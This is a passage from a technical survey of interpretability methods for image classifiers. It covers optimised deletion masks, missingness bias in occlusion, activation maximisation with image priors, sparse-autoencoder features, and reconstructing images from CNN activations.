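Fong and Vedaldi removed the arbitrary square by having gradient descent choose which pixels to delete. Their mask m gives each pixel a value between 1 (keep) and 0 (delete), and the basic version minimises

λ‖1 − m‖₁ + f_c(Φ(x; m)),

where Φ(x; m) is the altered image and f_c is the network's score for class c. The first term penalises deletion and the second penalises whatever score remains, so the solution is a small region whose removal destroys the classification. A companion version looks for the smallest region that preserves the score. Deletion could mean replacing pixels with a constant colour, adding noise or blurring.

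Without constraints, the optimiser produced masks that fooled the network. In one photograph, the mask added sharp, unnatural marks to the sky but left the pole it should have deleted. Fong and Vedaldi therefore used a coarse 28 × 28 mask, penalised rough edges, shifted the image slightly at random during the optimisation and relied mainly on blur. The improved masks also lowered the scores of 5,000 images with the other two kinds of deletion, which suggests that they covered relevant regions and did not just exploit a weakness to blur.

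They then used the masks on 3,558 photographs of animals from 76 classes, with the eyes and feet marked. On average, the eyes mattered more than the feet in every class, much more for tigers but only slightly more for bison. The sample is much larger than five dogs, but the test measures how important the parts are, not whether the network matches them across images.

Bansal and colleagues found that these optimised masks changed with the blur radius and the number of steps. Blurring does not always remove the evidence for a class. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 photographs in full, the average probability of the correct class was still 0.32. On a test of whether a map's highest point falls on the right object, Fong and Vedaldi's masks scored 37.5% and plain occlusion 44.5%. Fong and Vedaldi had not expected their masks to do well on this test, because a minimal mask may cover only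 a small part of an object or something that often appears with it.

### The square is part of the picture too

A CNN's input can't have a hole in it, so a covered region has to be filled with something. In one of Agarwal and Nguyen's examples, covering part of a freight car with a grey square lowered the class probability from 0.832 to 0.391. Greying out patches of background, with the car still visible, lowered it to 0.003. This larger drop probably occurred because the image was unlike any the network had trained on, not because the background was better evidence for a freight car.

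Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, blacked out 16 × 16 patches of ImageNet photographs and found that the predictions of ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, shifted towards "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". The label often changed even when they blacked out the least relevant patches first. Once they had blacked out a quarter of the image, most of the new labels had little to do with the original.

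Balasubramanian and Feizi (2022), in *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks*, found that blacking out random patches hurt ResNet-50's performance more than blacking out the most important patches first. They attribute this to shape, since scattered black squares look like a crossword, while the important patches tend to form one solid block. A single sliding square should therefore do less damage than scattered patches. Because the square has the same size and colour at every position, comparing drops between positions is probably more reliable than relying on the absolute size of a drop.

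The problem is worse for LIME, a popular method that greys out many random regions at once and fits a linear model to the resulting scores. When Jain and colleagues ran LIME with eight different fill colours, the explanations for ResNet-50 were hardly more similar to each other than random ones were.

Covering an object can also leave clues to what it was. Agarwal and Nguyen cut the bird out of 1,000 photographs and filled the gap in four ways. An Inception-v3 classifier recognised 92.3% of the birds in the original photographs, 26.4% after blurring, and 13.3% after greying out, which left the silhouette visible. After inpainting, in which a generative model fills the gap with plausible background, it recognised 8.9%. Noise gave the lowest figure, 4.4%, but it isn't necessarily the best filler, because it may also have disrupted the network's use of the surroundings.

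Balasubramanian and Feizi isolated the effect of the mask's outline by cutting the mask into four pieces and moving them to opposite corners. For sunglasses, a black or grey mask in the right shape reduced accuracy much less, relative to the cut-up mask, than their own masking method did. An experimenter using such a mask would overestimate how much the network relied on the rest of the picture. Colour can mislead in the other direction. When the cover was black, the network often mistook a prairie grouse for a black grouse.

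### Better ways to remove pixels

*A New Method to Visualize Deep Neural Networks* (2016) averages the prediction over many sampled fillings instead of using grey, which can take hours for a single image. Inpainting needs only one filling, but if the experimenter covers a dog's snout, the generative model may draw another snout.

Retraining a network on partly covered images makes the filler familiar to it. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) replaced a random 90% of each ImageNet image's pixels with the mean colour, and the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. New networks trained from scratch on such images reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained most of the information needed for classification, and most of the original drop occurred because the first network had not been trained on images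 like them.

They showed how this can affect an evaluation, using artificial data in which only 4 of 16 inputs carried information. They removed the inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the useless ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as if the order were good, but with retraining it stayed level until they had removed all 12 useless inputs.

However, the retrained network is not the one under study. This matters most when the image contains redundant evidence, because the new network may learn to use pixels that the original ignored. The test measures how much information is left in the image, and only indirectly shows what the original network relied on. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also found that the test favours blurry maps when used as a benchmark for saliency maps.

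Balasubramanian and Feizi's method, layer masking, keeps the original weights. It carries the mask through the network and, before each convolution, pads the edge of the visible region with averages of neighbouring values, so that the filters aren't applied across a sharp artificial edge. With this method, ResNet-50's top-1 accuracy stayed above 70% when half of the image was removed in 16 × 16 patches. Vision transformers process images as patches, so Jain and colleagues could leave out the covered ones. Most predictions then stayed the same or changed to something related.

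These remedies are not yet routine. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) slides a 5 × 5 window of slight noise over the image and then clips the pixel values. The clipping sets darker-than-average pixels to the mean colour, so how much the window changes the image depends on how dark the object is.

The recent remedy that needs the least computation corrects the network's class scores without changing the image or the network. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a classifier that correctly labelled a brain scan "tumor" but switched to "healthy" when black patches covered irrelevant areas and left the tumour visible. They trained a single linear layer on the class scores to make the corrected prediction for a masked image match the network's label for the full image. This consistently reduced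 the bias on medical images, text and tables, and often did better than retraining. Because the correction uses only the class scores, it can undo a general tilt towards "healthy" but cannot detect whether a silhouette has revealed the object. Their image classifier was a vision transformer, so the result may not carry over to CNNs.

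## Generating images that excite a chosen unit

The deconvnet and the occlusion map both start from a photograph, so they can only pick out what is in it. Activation maximisation starts from random noise instead. The experimenter keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts the pixels step by step until a chosen unit responds strongly. Erhan and colleagues introduced the technique in 2009, before AlexNet, and much of the work since then has gone into making the images easier to interpret.

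### Climbing the gradient

Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization*, state the task as finding the image

x* = argmaxₓ [a(x) − R(x)],

where a(x) is the unit's activation and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unlike photographs. In practice they alternate two operations. They move the image a small step η along the gradient ∂a/∂x, the kind of derivative that Simonyan and colleagues displayed as a saliency map. Then they apply a mild correction r, such as a blur:

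x ← r(x + η ∂a/∂x).

The target may be one position in a feature map, a whole channel or a class score. For classes, *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) recommends maximising the score before the softmax rather than the probability after it. Suppose there are only two classes and both score 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second class's score to −2 raises the first's probability to 0.98 without adding any evidence for it. Olah and colleagues got better images from scores, but they note that this may be because the softmax is harder to optimise through. Google's DeepDream program of 2015 used a related objective, starting from a photograph and strengthening whatever a whole layer already detected in it.

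### What happens without a penalty

*Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled* (2014) generated images by following the gradient of a class probability with no penalty. The network's confidence soon passed 99.99%, but the images were unrecognisable. Such images typically contain extreme pixel values and dense high-frequency patterns, which change from light to dark over very few pixels.

An edge filter with weights (−1, 1) shows why the pixel values become extreme. Its activation on a patch of two pixels is x₂ − x₁. Doubling the contrast doubles the activation, so no image gives the highest activation, and the pixel values grow for as long as the program runs.

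The fine patterns are harder to explain, but Olah and colleagues think strides and pooling are an important part of the cause. If a filter three pixels wide moves two pixels at a time, it covers pixels 1 to 3, then 3 to 5, then 5 to 7. Pixels 3 and 5 each lie under two positions of the filter and pixel 4 under only one, so pixel 4 receives fewer contributions than its neighbours in the backward pass. The gradient therefore contains a regular grid unrelated to what the unit detects, and every step adds some of that grid to the image.

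Yosinski and colleagues suggest another cause, which they call a tentative hypothesis. In networks like AlexNet, the five first-layer edge filters tuned to the coarsest detail had an average activation of 90, compared with 5.4 for the five tuned to the finest. A second-layer unit that combines the two kinds probably needs larger weights on the fine filters, or they would hardly affect it. The backward pass multiplies by the same weights, so the gradient would favour fine detail.

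Both accounts explain why the search drifts towards fine patterns, but a more basic problem is that nothing stops it. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016) point out in *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* that training leaves a network's behaviour essentially unspecified for anything other than natural images. The meaningless patterns do excite the unit, much as a tiny alteration did change the label of Nie and colleagues' panda. To learn how the unit behaves on photographs, the experimenter has to keep the search near photographs, and every way of doing so adds something to the picture that did not come from the unit.

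### Penalties on extreme values and fine detail

The oldest remedy is to penalise large pixel values. With the penalty ½(x₁² + x₂²), the edge filter above has a single best patch, (−1, 1). Yosinski and colleagues get a similar effect with what they call L2 decay, which multiplies the image by a number slightly below one after each step. Mahendran and Vedaldi combine a steep penalty on bright or strongly coloured pixels with a hard limit at twice the typical value. They found that the limit alone left many pixels near their maximum.

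A total-variation penalty grows with the differences between neighbouring pixels. Adding ½(x₂ − x₁)² to the size penalty changes the edge filter's best patch from (−1, 1) to (−⅓, ⅓), which has a third of the contrast. A filter with weights (1, 1), which responds to plain brightness, has the best patch (1, 1) with or without the extra term, so the penalty weakens only the edge detector's picture. In Mahendran and Vedaldi's experiments, the standard form of the penalty produced isolated spikes, and a version that penalised large jumps more heavily removed the spikes but blurred the image.

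Blurring the image every few steps has much the same effect as penalising total variation, and it has the same drawback of softening edges along with other fine detail. Yosinski and colleagues combined blurring with L2 decay and two kinds of clipping, which set to zero the faintest pixels and those that contribute least to the activation. They estimated each pixel's contribution by multiplying its value by its gradient. Without clipping, every pixel shifts slightly in whatever direction increases the activation, and the background fills with patterns.

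Yosinski and colleagues tried 300 random combinations of penalty settings and kept four that gave recognisable images in different styles. For the "gorilla" class, one combination tended to give coarse shapes, another fine texture, and a third a sparse outline of the important regions. The network and the class stayed the same, so these differences came entirely from the penalties. They advise looking at all four images together.

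### Moving the image while optimising it

Another approach leaves the pixel values free but randomly transforms the image before each step. Olah and colleagues shift it by up to 16 pixels, rescale it by up to 5%, rotate it by up to 5 degrees and shift it again by up to 8 pixels. If a pattern excites the unit only when it lines up exactly with the grid set by the network's strides, a one-pixel shift removes its effect, so successive steps tend to cancel it, while a shape that excites the unit in every position keeps growing. Mahendran and Vedaldi use only random shifts, usually up to a quarter of the layer's stride, and find that these bring out larger and crisper structures in AlexNet's "tree frog" image.

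This procedure assumes that whatever really excites the unit will still excite it after small movements. That is probably true of many units, but the generated images cannot be evidence for it, because the procedure has already removed patterns that lack this tolerance. Finding out how a unit responds to a five-degree rotation requires measuring its response on real images.

### Optimising waves instead of pixels

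An image is a sum of coarse and fine waves. The Fourier transform gives each wave's magnitude (its strength) and phase (where its crests fall). In photographs, the coarse waves are much stronger. Olah and colleagues therefore let the optimiser adjust the waves instead of the pixels, and rescale them so that all frequencies have equal energy. They also remove the correlation between colours, since red, green and blue values rise and fall together in real images.

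Rescaling changes how fast different components of the image develop. Suppose the amplitude of a coarse wave is 10 times one adjustable number, while the amplitude of a fine wave equals another. If the activation is equally sensitive to both waves, the gradient for the first number is 10 times as large, and each change in that number has 10 times the effect on the image. The coarse wave therefore grows 100 times as fast.

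The rescaling changes which of the best images the search reaches first, but not which images are best. Olah and colleagues could not tell whether it only speeds up the search or also leads it to different solutions. Their runs of 2,560 steps had not converged, and the images kept improving with more steps, so what the viewer sees depends partly on when the program stopped. When they switched off every other remedy, the rescaling still seemed to reduce the high-frequency patterns.

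Fel and colleagues introduced magnitude-constrained optimisation (MACO) in 2023. According to *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025), MACO fixes the magnitudes of an image's component waves at those of a typical image and optimises only their phases. High-frequency noise can't build up, because no wave can become stronger than it is in a typical image. But every unit's picture then has the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. If one unit responds best to smooth surfaces and another to fine mesh, MACO can show the difference only through the arrangement of the waves.

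### Borrowing from real images

A generator is a second network, trained to turn a list of numbers into a realistic image. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) uses generators to constrain the search. The optimiser changes the generator's input numbers z to maximise a(G(z)), the unit's activation on the generated image G(z), so the search covers only images that the generator can make. Olah and colleagues consider such learned models the most photorealistic option, but both they and Görgün and colleagues object that a viewer can't tell which details the unit responds to and which the generator added. For instance, if a unit responds only to a beak, a generator trained on whole birds may well draw the rest of the bird.

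VITAL, the method of Görgün and colleagues, uses real images as references, without a generator. For a class unit, the references are random photographs from the class, and for an internal unit they are the image patches that activate it most strongly. Instead of maximising the unit's activation, VITAL adjusts the generated image until each channel, at several layers, has about the same distribution of activations as it has for the references.

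The method compares two spreads by sorting their values. Suppose a channel's activations at three positions of the generated image are 5, 0 and 4, and the references' sorted values average 1, 2 and 6. Pairing largest with largest gives the targets 6, 1 and 2, and the mean squared error is (1 + 1 + 4)/3 = 2. The 4 has to fall to 2 to match, because the references have only one high value. Matching the spread in this way discourages the repeated copies of an object that fill many other generated images.

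For internal units, VITAL also multiplies each activation by its relevance to the unit, so that grass behind a bird does not appear in the picture generated for a beak detector. It calculates relevance with LRP, so any faults in LRP also affect these pictures.

Görgün and colleagues checked whether the network under study assigned each image of an ImageNet class to the intended class, and whether CLIP, a separate model trained on images and text, did too. The table gives the percentages for two CNNs. DeepInversion, an earlier method, also matches feature statistics but cannot depict internal units.

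| Method | ResNet-50: same network | ResNet-50: CLIP | DenseNet-121: same network | DenseNet-121: CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourier optimisation | 21.3 | 6.7 | 15.5 | 4.9 |
| MACO | 29.4 | 12.9 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| DeepInversion | 100.0 | 29.9 | 100.0 | 10.0 |
| VITAL | 99.9 | 66.6 | 99.9 | 58.7 |
| Real photographs | – | 69.1 | – | 70.6 |

The low figures for Fourier optimisation and MACO are surprising, since both methods directly raise the class score. Görgün and colleagues attribute them to irrelevant features that mislead the network. The objective does not limit the other class scores, so a pattern that raises several of them can give the wrong class the highest score.

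VITAL's images are easier to recognise, according to both CLIP and the 58 people who rated or described the images. But part of this advantage follows from the design, because an image whose features match those of real pineapple photographs ought to look like a pineapple. For the same reason, VITAL is poorly suited to finding a trigger that the reference images lack, which was one of the main reasons for generating images. Among the methods that generate images, it is close to displaying the photographs that activate a unit most.

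### From edges to objects

Generated images show much the same progression with depth as Zeiler and Fergus's deconvnet projections, although no photograph supplies their structure. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) applied Fourier optimisation to several networks, including MobileNet, a small CNN. MobileNet's early layers gave edges, stripes and fine textures. The middle layers gave honeycombs, grids, checkerboards and spirals, and the last layers gave fur, eyes and shapes that suggested flowers or faces. The images for class scores contained recognisable objects, such as the spotted red backs of ladybirds.

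The number of layers affects how quickly the patterns become more complex. Mahendran and Vedaldi compared AlexNet and VGG-M, which have five convolutional layers, with VGG-16, which has thirteen. Patterns as complex as those in AlexNet's fifth layer appeared around the tenth or eleventh layer of VGG-16, and its last two convolutional layers had even more complex patterns.

The proportion of deeper images that depict a nameable thing is less certain. Yosinski and colleagues reported wheels, eyes, shoulders, faces and bottles, but they chose the examples in their main figure by hand and published the rest separately. Mahendran and Vedaldi deliberately showed the first few channels of each layer instead. They found that some patterns evoked objects or parts, but most had no obvious meaning. The progression from simple to complex images is well supported because it appears in all of these studies.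 The claim that it ends in "parts and objects" depends more on which channels the researchers displayed.

Class images also tend to be jumbled. An ostrich image, for example, may contain several heads but no complete ostrich. Mahendran and Vedaldi take this as a sign that the network tolerates large changes in pose and arrangement. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, attribute it partly to the optimisation. A gradient step raises the "ostrich" score both by sharpening the ostrich already in the image and by starting another elsewhere. They got far fewer duplicates by beginning with a blurry image and then updating the centre more often than the edges. The jumbled images show that jumbled objects can score highly, but not that they score higher than whole ones.

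### Units with several triggers

One image per unit is misleading if the unit responds to several different things. Yosinski and colleagues found a fifth-layer channel in their AlexNet-like network that responded most strongly to dog faces but also to flowers on a blanket. The generated images partly revealed the response to flowers. The nine photographs that activated the channel most, and their deconvnet projections, would not have revealed it, because none of the photographs contained flowers.

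Running the program again from different noise does not reliably bring out such alternatives. Erhan and colleagues had found that different starting points usually led to the same image. Nguyen and colleagues therefore choose the starting points from real images. For a class such as "bell pepper", their method works as follows:

1. Run the roughly 1,300 training photographs through the network and record the 4,096 activations of the second-last layer for each.
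2. Compress these to 50 numbers and then to two, keeping similar photographs close together.
3. Divide the resulting map into ten clusters.
4. Average the 15 photographs nearest the centre of each cluster.
5. Run activation maximisation from each average instead of from noise.

The ten images for "bell pepper" included a single red pepper on white, a group of red peppers, and green ones on the plant. For "grocery store" they included rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network ranked "grocery store" second for two of these images, behind "custard apple" for one and "fig" for the other. Many of the training photographs for that class show nothing but fruit or vegetables, which helps explain these rankings.

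For hidden units, Nguyen and colleagues used the 1,000 validation images that activated the unit most, and found more variety in higher layers than in lower ones. However, the method always returns ten images, even if only one kind of image excites the unit. Each also starts as a blurred average of real photographs, and traces of that average may remain in the result.

Olah and colleagues generate several images together and add a term to the objective that pushes them apart. For each image they compute a table G, whose entry for channels i and j is the sum over all positions of the two channels' activations multiplied together. It records which channels are active in the same places, but not where those places are. The diversity term is

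C = −Σₐ Σ_{b≠a} cos(Gₐ, G_b),

where the cosine is 1 for two images with the same pattern of co-active channels. Maximising C along with the activation makes the images differ in texture and style.

One channel of GoogLeNet, a 2014 ImageNet classifier, shows why this helps. The single image generated for it had two eyes and downward curves, like the top of a dog's head. The diverse set included images without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that the channel responded to fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and car bodies. However, the pressure to differ can also add unrelated details, such as eyes, an example given by Olah and colleagues, so a new object in a diverse image is only a hypothesis until it is checked against photographs.

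### Single channels or learned directions

A single channel may be the wrong thing to depict if it responds to both cats and cars. A layer's activations at one position form a vector h, with one number per channel. Each channel is one axis, but a network could equally well represent "cat" by a combination of channels, which is a direction between the axes. Olah and colleagues generated images for random directions and found that many were interpretable, though fewer than for single channels. This suggests that the axes are somewhat special, but it does not show whether better directions exist.

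Researchers now look for such directions with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rewrite h as a list z, often much longer than h, in which only a few numbers are far from zero. A typical version minimises

‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the learned directions. The first term keeps the reconstruction accurate, and the second keeps the list sparse. To depict feature j, the experimenter maximises zⱼ instead of a channel's activation, with all the usual remedies.

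Park, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images*, trained a CNN on over 100,000 microscope images of neurons grown from healthy people and from patients with Parkinson's disease. Single channels responded to both mitochondria and lysosomes, which are different parts of the cell. The learned features separated such structures, and the images generated for these features showed recognisable arrangements, such as mitochondria and lysosomes clustered around the nucleus.

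Park and colleagues achieved this separation with a strong sparsity penalty, which left about three features active at each position. The autoencoder then failed to reproduce 72% of the variance in the CNN's activations, so the features give a clear picture of only a small part of what the layer computes. They still kept most of what distinguishes the disease groups, since a simple classifier reached 88.2% accuracy with the sparse features, against 90.3% with the original activations.

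Learned features can also have several triggers. Flovik (2025), in *SALVE*, trained a sparse autoencoder on the final pooled activations of ResNet-18, a small CNN. The generated image for one feature developed from noise into round shapes and then into objects with the dimpled texture of a golf ball. Another feature responded to towers on churches and to old column-shaped petrol pumps. Flovik edited the classifier's weights to suppress that feature, which revealed a difference that a generated image of a tower could not have shown. Accuracy fell for petrol pumps but hardly changed for churches, which have other distinguishing marks such as stained glass.

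For some purposes, CNNs may not need features learned by a sparse autoencoder. In *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025) used MACO to generate one image that excited all six of the units that contributed most to each prediction. With ordinary units, top-1 accuracy on these images was 92% for ResNet-50 and 11% for a vision transformer. With sparse autoencoder features, it was 83% for ResNet-50 and 99% for the transformer.

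This does not contradict Park and colleagues, because the two tests ask for different things. Six channels that each mix several triggers can still identify a class together, if the class is what their triggers have in common. A researcher who wants to know what one channel stands for gets no such help from the other five. (The 92% is also far above the 29% that Görgün and colleagues report for MACO on ResNet-50, so the choice of target can matter as much as the choice of remedy.)

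A mixed channel, such as GoogLeNet's for cats, foxes and cars, need not cause the network to make errors. A cat and a car seldom occupy the same patch of a photograph, so the channel would usually be responding to only one of them in any patch, and the other channels could distinguish which one. Activation maximisation doesn't use a photograph that would narrow the choice, so the mixture remains a problem in the generated image even when it has little effect on the network's accuracy.

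## Reconstructing an image from a layer's activations

Inversion means searching for an image that reproduces all of a layer's activations for a particular photograph, whereas activation maximisation usually targets one unit. Researchers call the layer's activations for a photograph its code, and invert the code to find out how much of the photograph the layer preserves.

### Searching for an image with the same code

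Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, were the first to apply this idea to the CNNs of the AlexNet era. For a photograph x₀ with code φ(x₀), they look for

x* = argminₓ [‖φ(x) − φ(x₀)‖² / ‖φ(x₀)‖² + λR(x)],

where R is an image prior, the same kind of penalty on extreme values and fine detail as in activation maximisation. The search again starts from random noise. Unlike the deconvnet, it takes no switches from the photograph, so everything in the result comes from the code, the prior or the starting noise.

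Many images usually share the same code. In the example from the first section, the filter [1,2] turned the signal [0,0,3,0,0,0] into [0,6,3,0,0]. Suppose the next layer keeps only the maximum, 6. A spike of 3 at any position except the first gives this code, and so do the flat signal [2,2,2,2,2,2] and the signal [6,0,0,0,0,0]. The layer is invariant to any change that turns one signal with this code into another. Some of these invariances are useful, such as the one to shifts, but others are unwanted, such as the one that makes a spike equivalent to a flat signal.

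The prior determines which of the matching signals the search returns. Among signals with a maximum response of 6, [0,1.2,2.4,0,0,0] and its shifted copies have the smallest sum of squares. With a penalty on size, the reconstruction would therefore be a scaled copy of the filter instead of the original spike.

### What survives from layer to layer

Mahendran and Vedaldi reconstructed 100 photographs from their activations at every layer of a near copy of AlexNet. The table gives the remaining distance between the activations of each photograph and those of its reconstruction, as a percentage of the average distance between the activations of different photographs.

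| Layer | Mismatch | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 10.0% | Nearly exact |
| Convolution 4 | 13.3% | Faithful but slightly fuzzy |
| Convolution 5 | 25.7% | Fuzzier, still recognisably the same scene |
| Fully connected 6 | 18.6% | Parts similar to the original's, rearranged |
| Fully connected 7 | 17.1% | As for layer 6 |
| Fully connected 8 (class scores) | 8.5% | Some of the original's parts, often repeated |

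The reconstruction from the last layer has the lowest mismatch but is one of the least faithful to the original image. Mismatch measures only how closely the activations agree, and the last layer's 1,000 class scores constrain an image much less than the tens of thousands of numbers in a convolutional layer.

Repeating the search from different starting noise shows some of the variety among images with similar activations. Mahendran and Vedaldi did this with VGG-16 in their 2016 paper. Reconstructions of a spoonbill from a late convolutional layer differed slightly in the position of the legs. Reconstructions from a fully connected layer repeated the bird or its parts at different places and sizes, and a monkey's eye came out about 20% larger than in the photograph. When the strength of the prior was suitable, AlexNet gave more than 80% of the reconstructions from most layers the same label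 as the original, so these odd pictures are nearly equivalent for classification.

Inverting part of a layer can show what that part encodes. Mahendran and Vedaldi found that inverting the early channels from one of AlexNet's two graphics cards recovered coarse colour, while inverting those from the other recovered fine changes in brightness, although nothing in the design required this. When they inverted only the central 5 × 5 positions of each layer, the reconstructed area was sometimes much smaller than the theoretical receptive field.

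They chose the strength of the prior partly by eye. Weakening it a hundredfold reduced the mismatch at the last layer from 8.5% to 5.3%, but with a much weaker prior the images barely resembled photographs. The pictures of foxes and flamingos were therefore selected from a set that also contains many meaningless patterns.

### Training a decoder

Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015), in *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, trained a second network, a decoder, to predict the photograph from its code. They trained one decoder f for each layer of AlexNet on the ImageNet training images, minimising the average of

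‖x − f(φ(x))‖².

For any given code, the reconstruction with the lowest mean squared error is the average of all natural images with that code, weighted by how common they are. Suppose a pixel is 0 in half of those images and 200 in the other half. Predicting either 0 or 200 gives a mean squared error of 20,000, while predicting 100 gives 10,000. The decoder therefore outputs 100, although none of the images has that value at that pixel. This averaging blurs the details that vary among the images and keeps the ones they share sharp.

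Mahendran and Vedaldi's reconstructions from the upper layers are sharper, but they lose the original colours and positions. Dosovitskiy and Brox's are blurry but keep the colours and rough positions of objects, even when made from the class scores. Their average pixel error roughly doubled between the fifth convolutional layer and the first fully connected one, and was still fairly low from the class scores.

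A likely reason is that the two methods penalise different mistakes. Suppose a code consists of two numbers, 10 times a measure of shape and 0.1 times a measure of colour, and both measures run from 0 to 1. For an object with a shape value of 1, getting the colour completely wrong changes the code by only about 1% of its length. A search that ends with a mismatch of 10% or 20% may therefore leave the colour wrong. A decoder trained to minimise pixel error learns to multiply the second number by 10 and recovers the colour exactly. An optimised reconstruction can therefore lack colour even when the code contains it.

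A good reconstruction can also mislead, because the decoder learns what photographs usually look like. Dosovitskiy and Brox trained other decoders on hand-designed descriptors, such as SIFT, computed from greyscale versions of the images. These decoders often coloured grass, sky and sea correctly, although the descriptors contained no colour. In some pictures they produced the wrong colour or left areas grey. A correct detail in a reconstruction is evidence that the code contains it only if the decoder could not have inferred it from other details.

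Dosovitskiy and Brox trained AlexNet's weights together with the decoder's to estimate how much detail was lost because AlexNet had been trained for classification. The retrained pair reproduced photographs almost perfectly from the fifth convolutional layer. That layer can evidently hold nearly all the information in an image, and AlexNet loses detail there because its training did not reward keeping it. They also replaced every nonzero activation in the first fully connected layer with the same positive value. This hardly changed the reconstructions, so almost all the recoverable information at that layer is in which units are nonzero.

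### Filling in the missing detail

Later decoders return one plausible image instead of an average. *Generating Images with Perceptual Similarity Metrics based on Deep Networks* (2016) attributed the earlier blur to averaging. According to *Inverting Supervised Representations with Autoregressive Neural Density Models* (2018), it addressed this partly by rewarding reconstructions that a second network, trained to spot fakes, classified as real. Recent methods use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step.

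In *FeatInv*, Neukirch, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2025) conditioned a pretrained diffusion model on the last feature maps of three ImageNet classifiers: ResNet-50, the newer CNN ConvNeXt, and the vision transformer SwinV2. They reconstructed 10,000 validation photographs from each classifier's feature maps, then repeated this after averaging every feature map over its positions, as many classifiers do just before computing class scores. The table shows how often the classifier's top prediction for the original was also its top prediction for the reconstruction and, in brackets, how often it was among the top five.

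| Classifier | From the full feature maps | From the averaged maps |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 63% (87%) | 22% (47%) |
| ConvNeXt | 76% (94%) | 18% (42%) |
| SwinV2 | 81% (95%) | 23% (47%) |

The layout of the feature maps clearly contains much of the information the diffusion model needs to reconstruct an image. ConvNeXt's reconstructions also matched the originals closely in colour and fine detail, while ResNet-50's tended to show the right kind of object in the right place but with different colours and textures. Neukirch and colleagues attribute this mainly to a difference between older and newer architectures. But the two newer networks were also trained on a larger image dataset, so architecture may not fully explain the difference.

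A generated detail may not have been in the original photograph. In *Conditioning Source and Velocity*, Perera, Merlos and colleagues (2026) model this uncertainty explicitly. Their first network predicts the average of the images that fit the code and how those images vary around it. Their second network turns a random draw from that distribution into a sharp image, using the code again at every step. On five networks, including ConvNeXt, the method's reconstructions scored better than those of all the competing methods on three standard measures of visual similarity to the originals. However, a reconstruction can look more like the original while matching its pixels less closely. When FIA-Flow, an earlier method, took five steps instead of one to invert ConvNeXt, its error on a perceptual measure fell from 0.201 to 0.186, but its pixel-by-pixel accuracy also fell, from 21.86 to 21.20 decibels.

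*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) proposes tracing a chosen feature back through the computation that produced it, instead of searching for a matching image. This may better show what in a particular photograph produced the feature. But like the deconvnet, the method uses the photograph's activations at earlier layers, so its pictures cannot show how much of the photograph the later code retains by itself.

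### Many images that excite one unit

The idea of a set of equivalent images also applies to a single unit. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, took their example from the visual cortex, where some cells respond to stripes of a certain width and direction whatever the stripes' position, or phase. A standard model of such a cell uses two striped filters a quarter of a cycle apart. For stripes with phase θ, the filters respond with cos θ and sin θ, and the model adds the squares of these responses. Since cos²θ + sin²θ = 1, the result is the same at every phase.

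In a less perfect cell, the response might vary between 80% and 100% of the maximum. Activation maximisation would then tend to return the one best phase every time, and the picture would look just like that of a cell with no phase invariance. Cadena and colleagues therefore optimise a batch of images together, maximising

Σᵢ a(xᵢ) + α Σᵢ log P(xᵢ) + λ min d(xᵢ, xⱼ).

The first term is the unit's activation and the second is an image prior. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, measured by their activations in the preceding layer. Using the average distance instead would let the images cluster at two opposite phases and leave the phases between them empty. For each unit in the trained networks, Cadena and colleagues chose the largest λ that kept the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

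They applied this to VGG-19, a slightly deeper version of VGG-16. In one early layer with 256 units, the smallest distance between images could at least double, and for some units grow a hundredfold, while activation fell by no more than 10%. The images could vary much less for units in a network with random weights, so training must have produced most of this invariance.

Some units responded to textures. One detected a dark grid of a certain scale, and neither the position of the lines nor their direction made much difference. To check such cases, Cadena and colleagues generated a texture twice as wide as the unit's receptive field and found that crops from anywhere in it excited the unit strongly. This is near-perfect phase invariance. (The check has to use a single position in the feature map. Maximising a whole channel produces a repeating texture in any case.)

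Other units responded to shapes in a fixed place. One needed a circular shape in the lower half of its receptive field but tolerated small local changes in the shape's outline, size and colour. Averaging two images that excited this unit, pixel by pixel, usually produced a third that did too, whereas averaging two grids spoiled the pattern. In most of the layers, units with more of one kind of tolerance tended to have less of the other.

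ResNet-50's early layers, by contrast, had almost no phase-invariant units, though many units tolerated local deformation. The two networks had trained on the same images and reached similar accuracy, so training can produce phase invariance in early layers, but classifying photographs doesn't require it.

### Images that match for the network but not for people

In the study of perception, metamers are physically different stimuli that look or sound the same to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) generated the equivalent for networks. They started from white noise and adjusted it until its activations at a chosen stage matched those of a photograph. They used no image prior, because a prior would hide unnatural images that also match. They accepted a result only if the activations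 matched far better than those of random pairs of images and the network gave the result the same label as the photograph.

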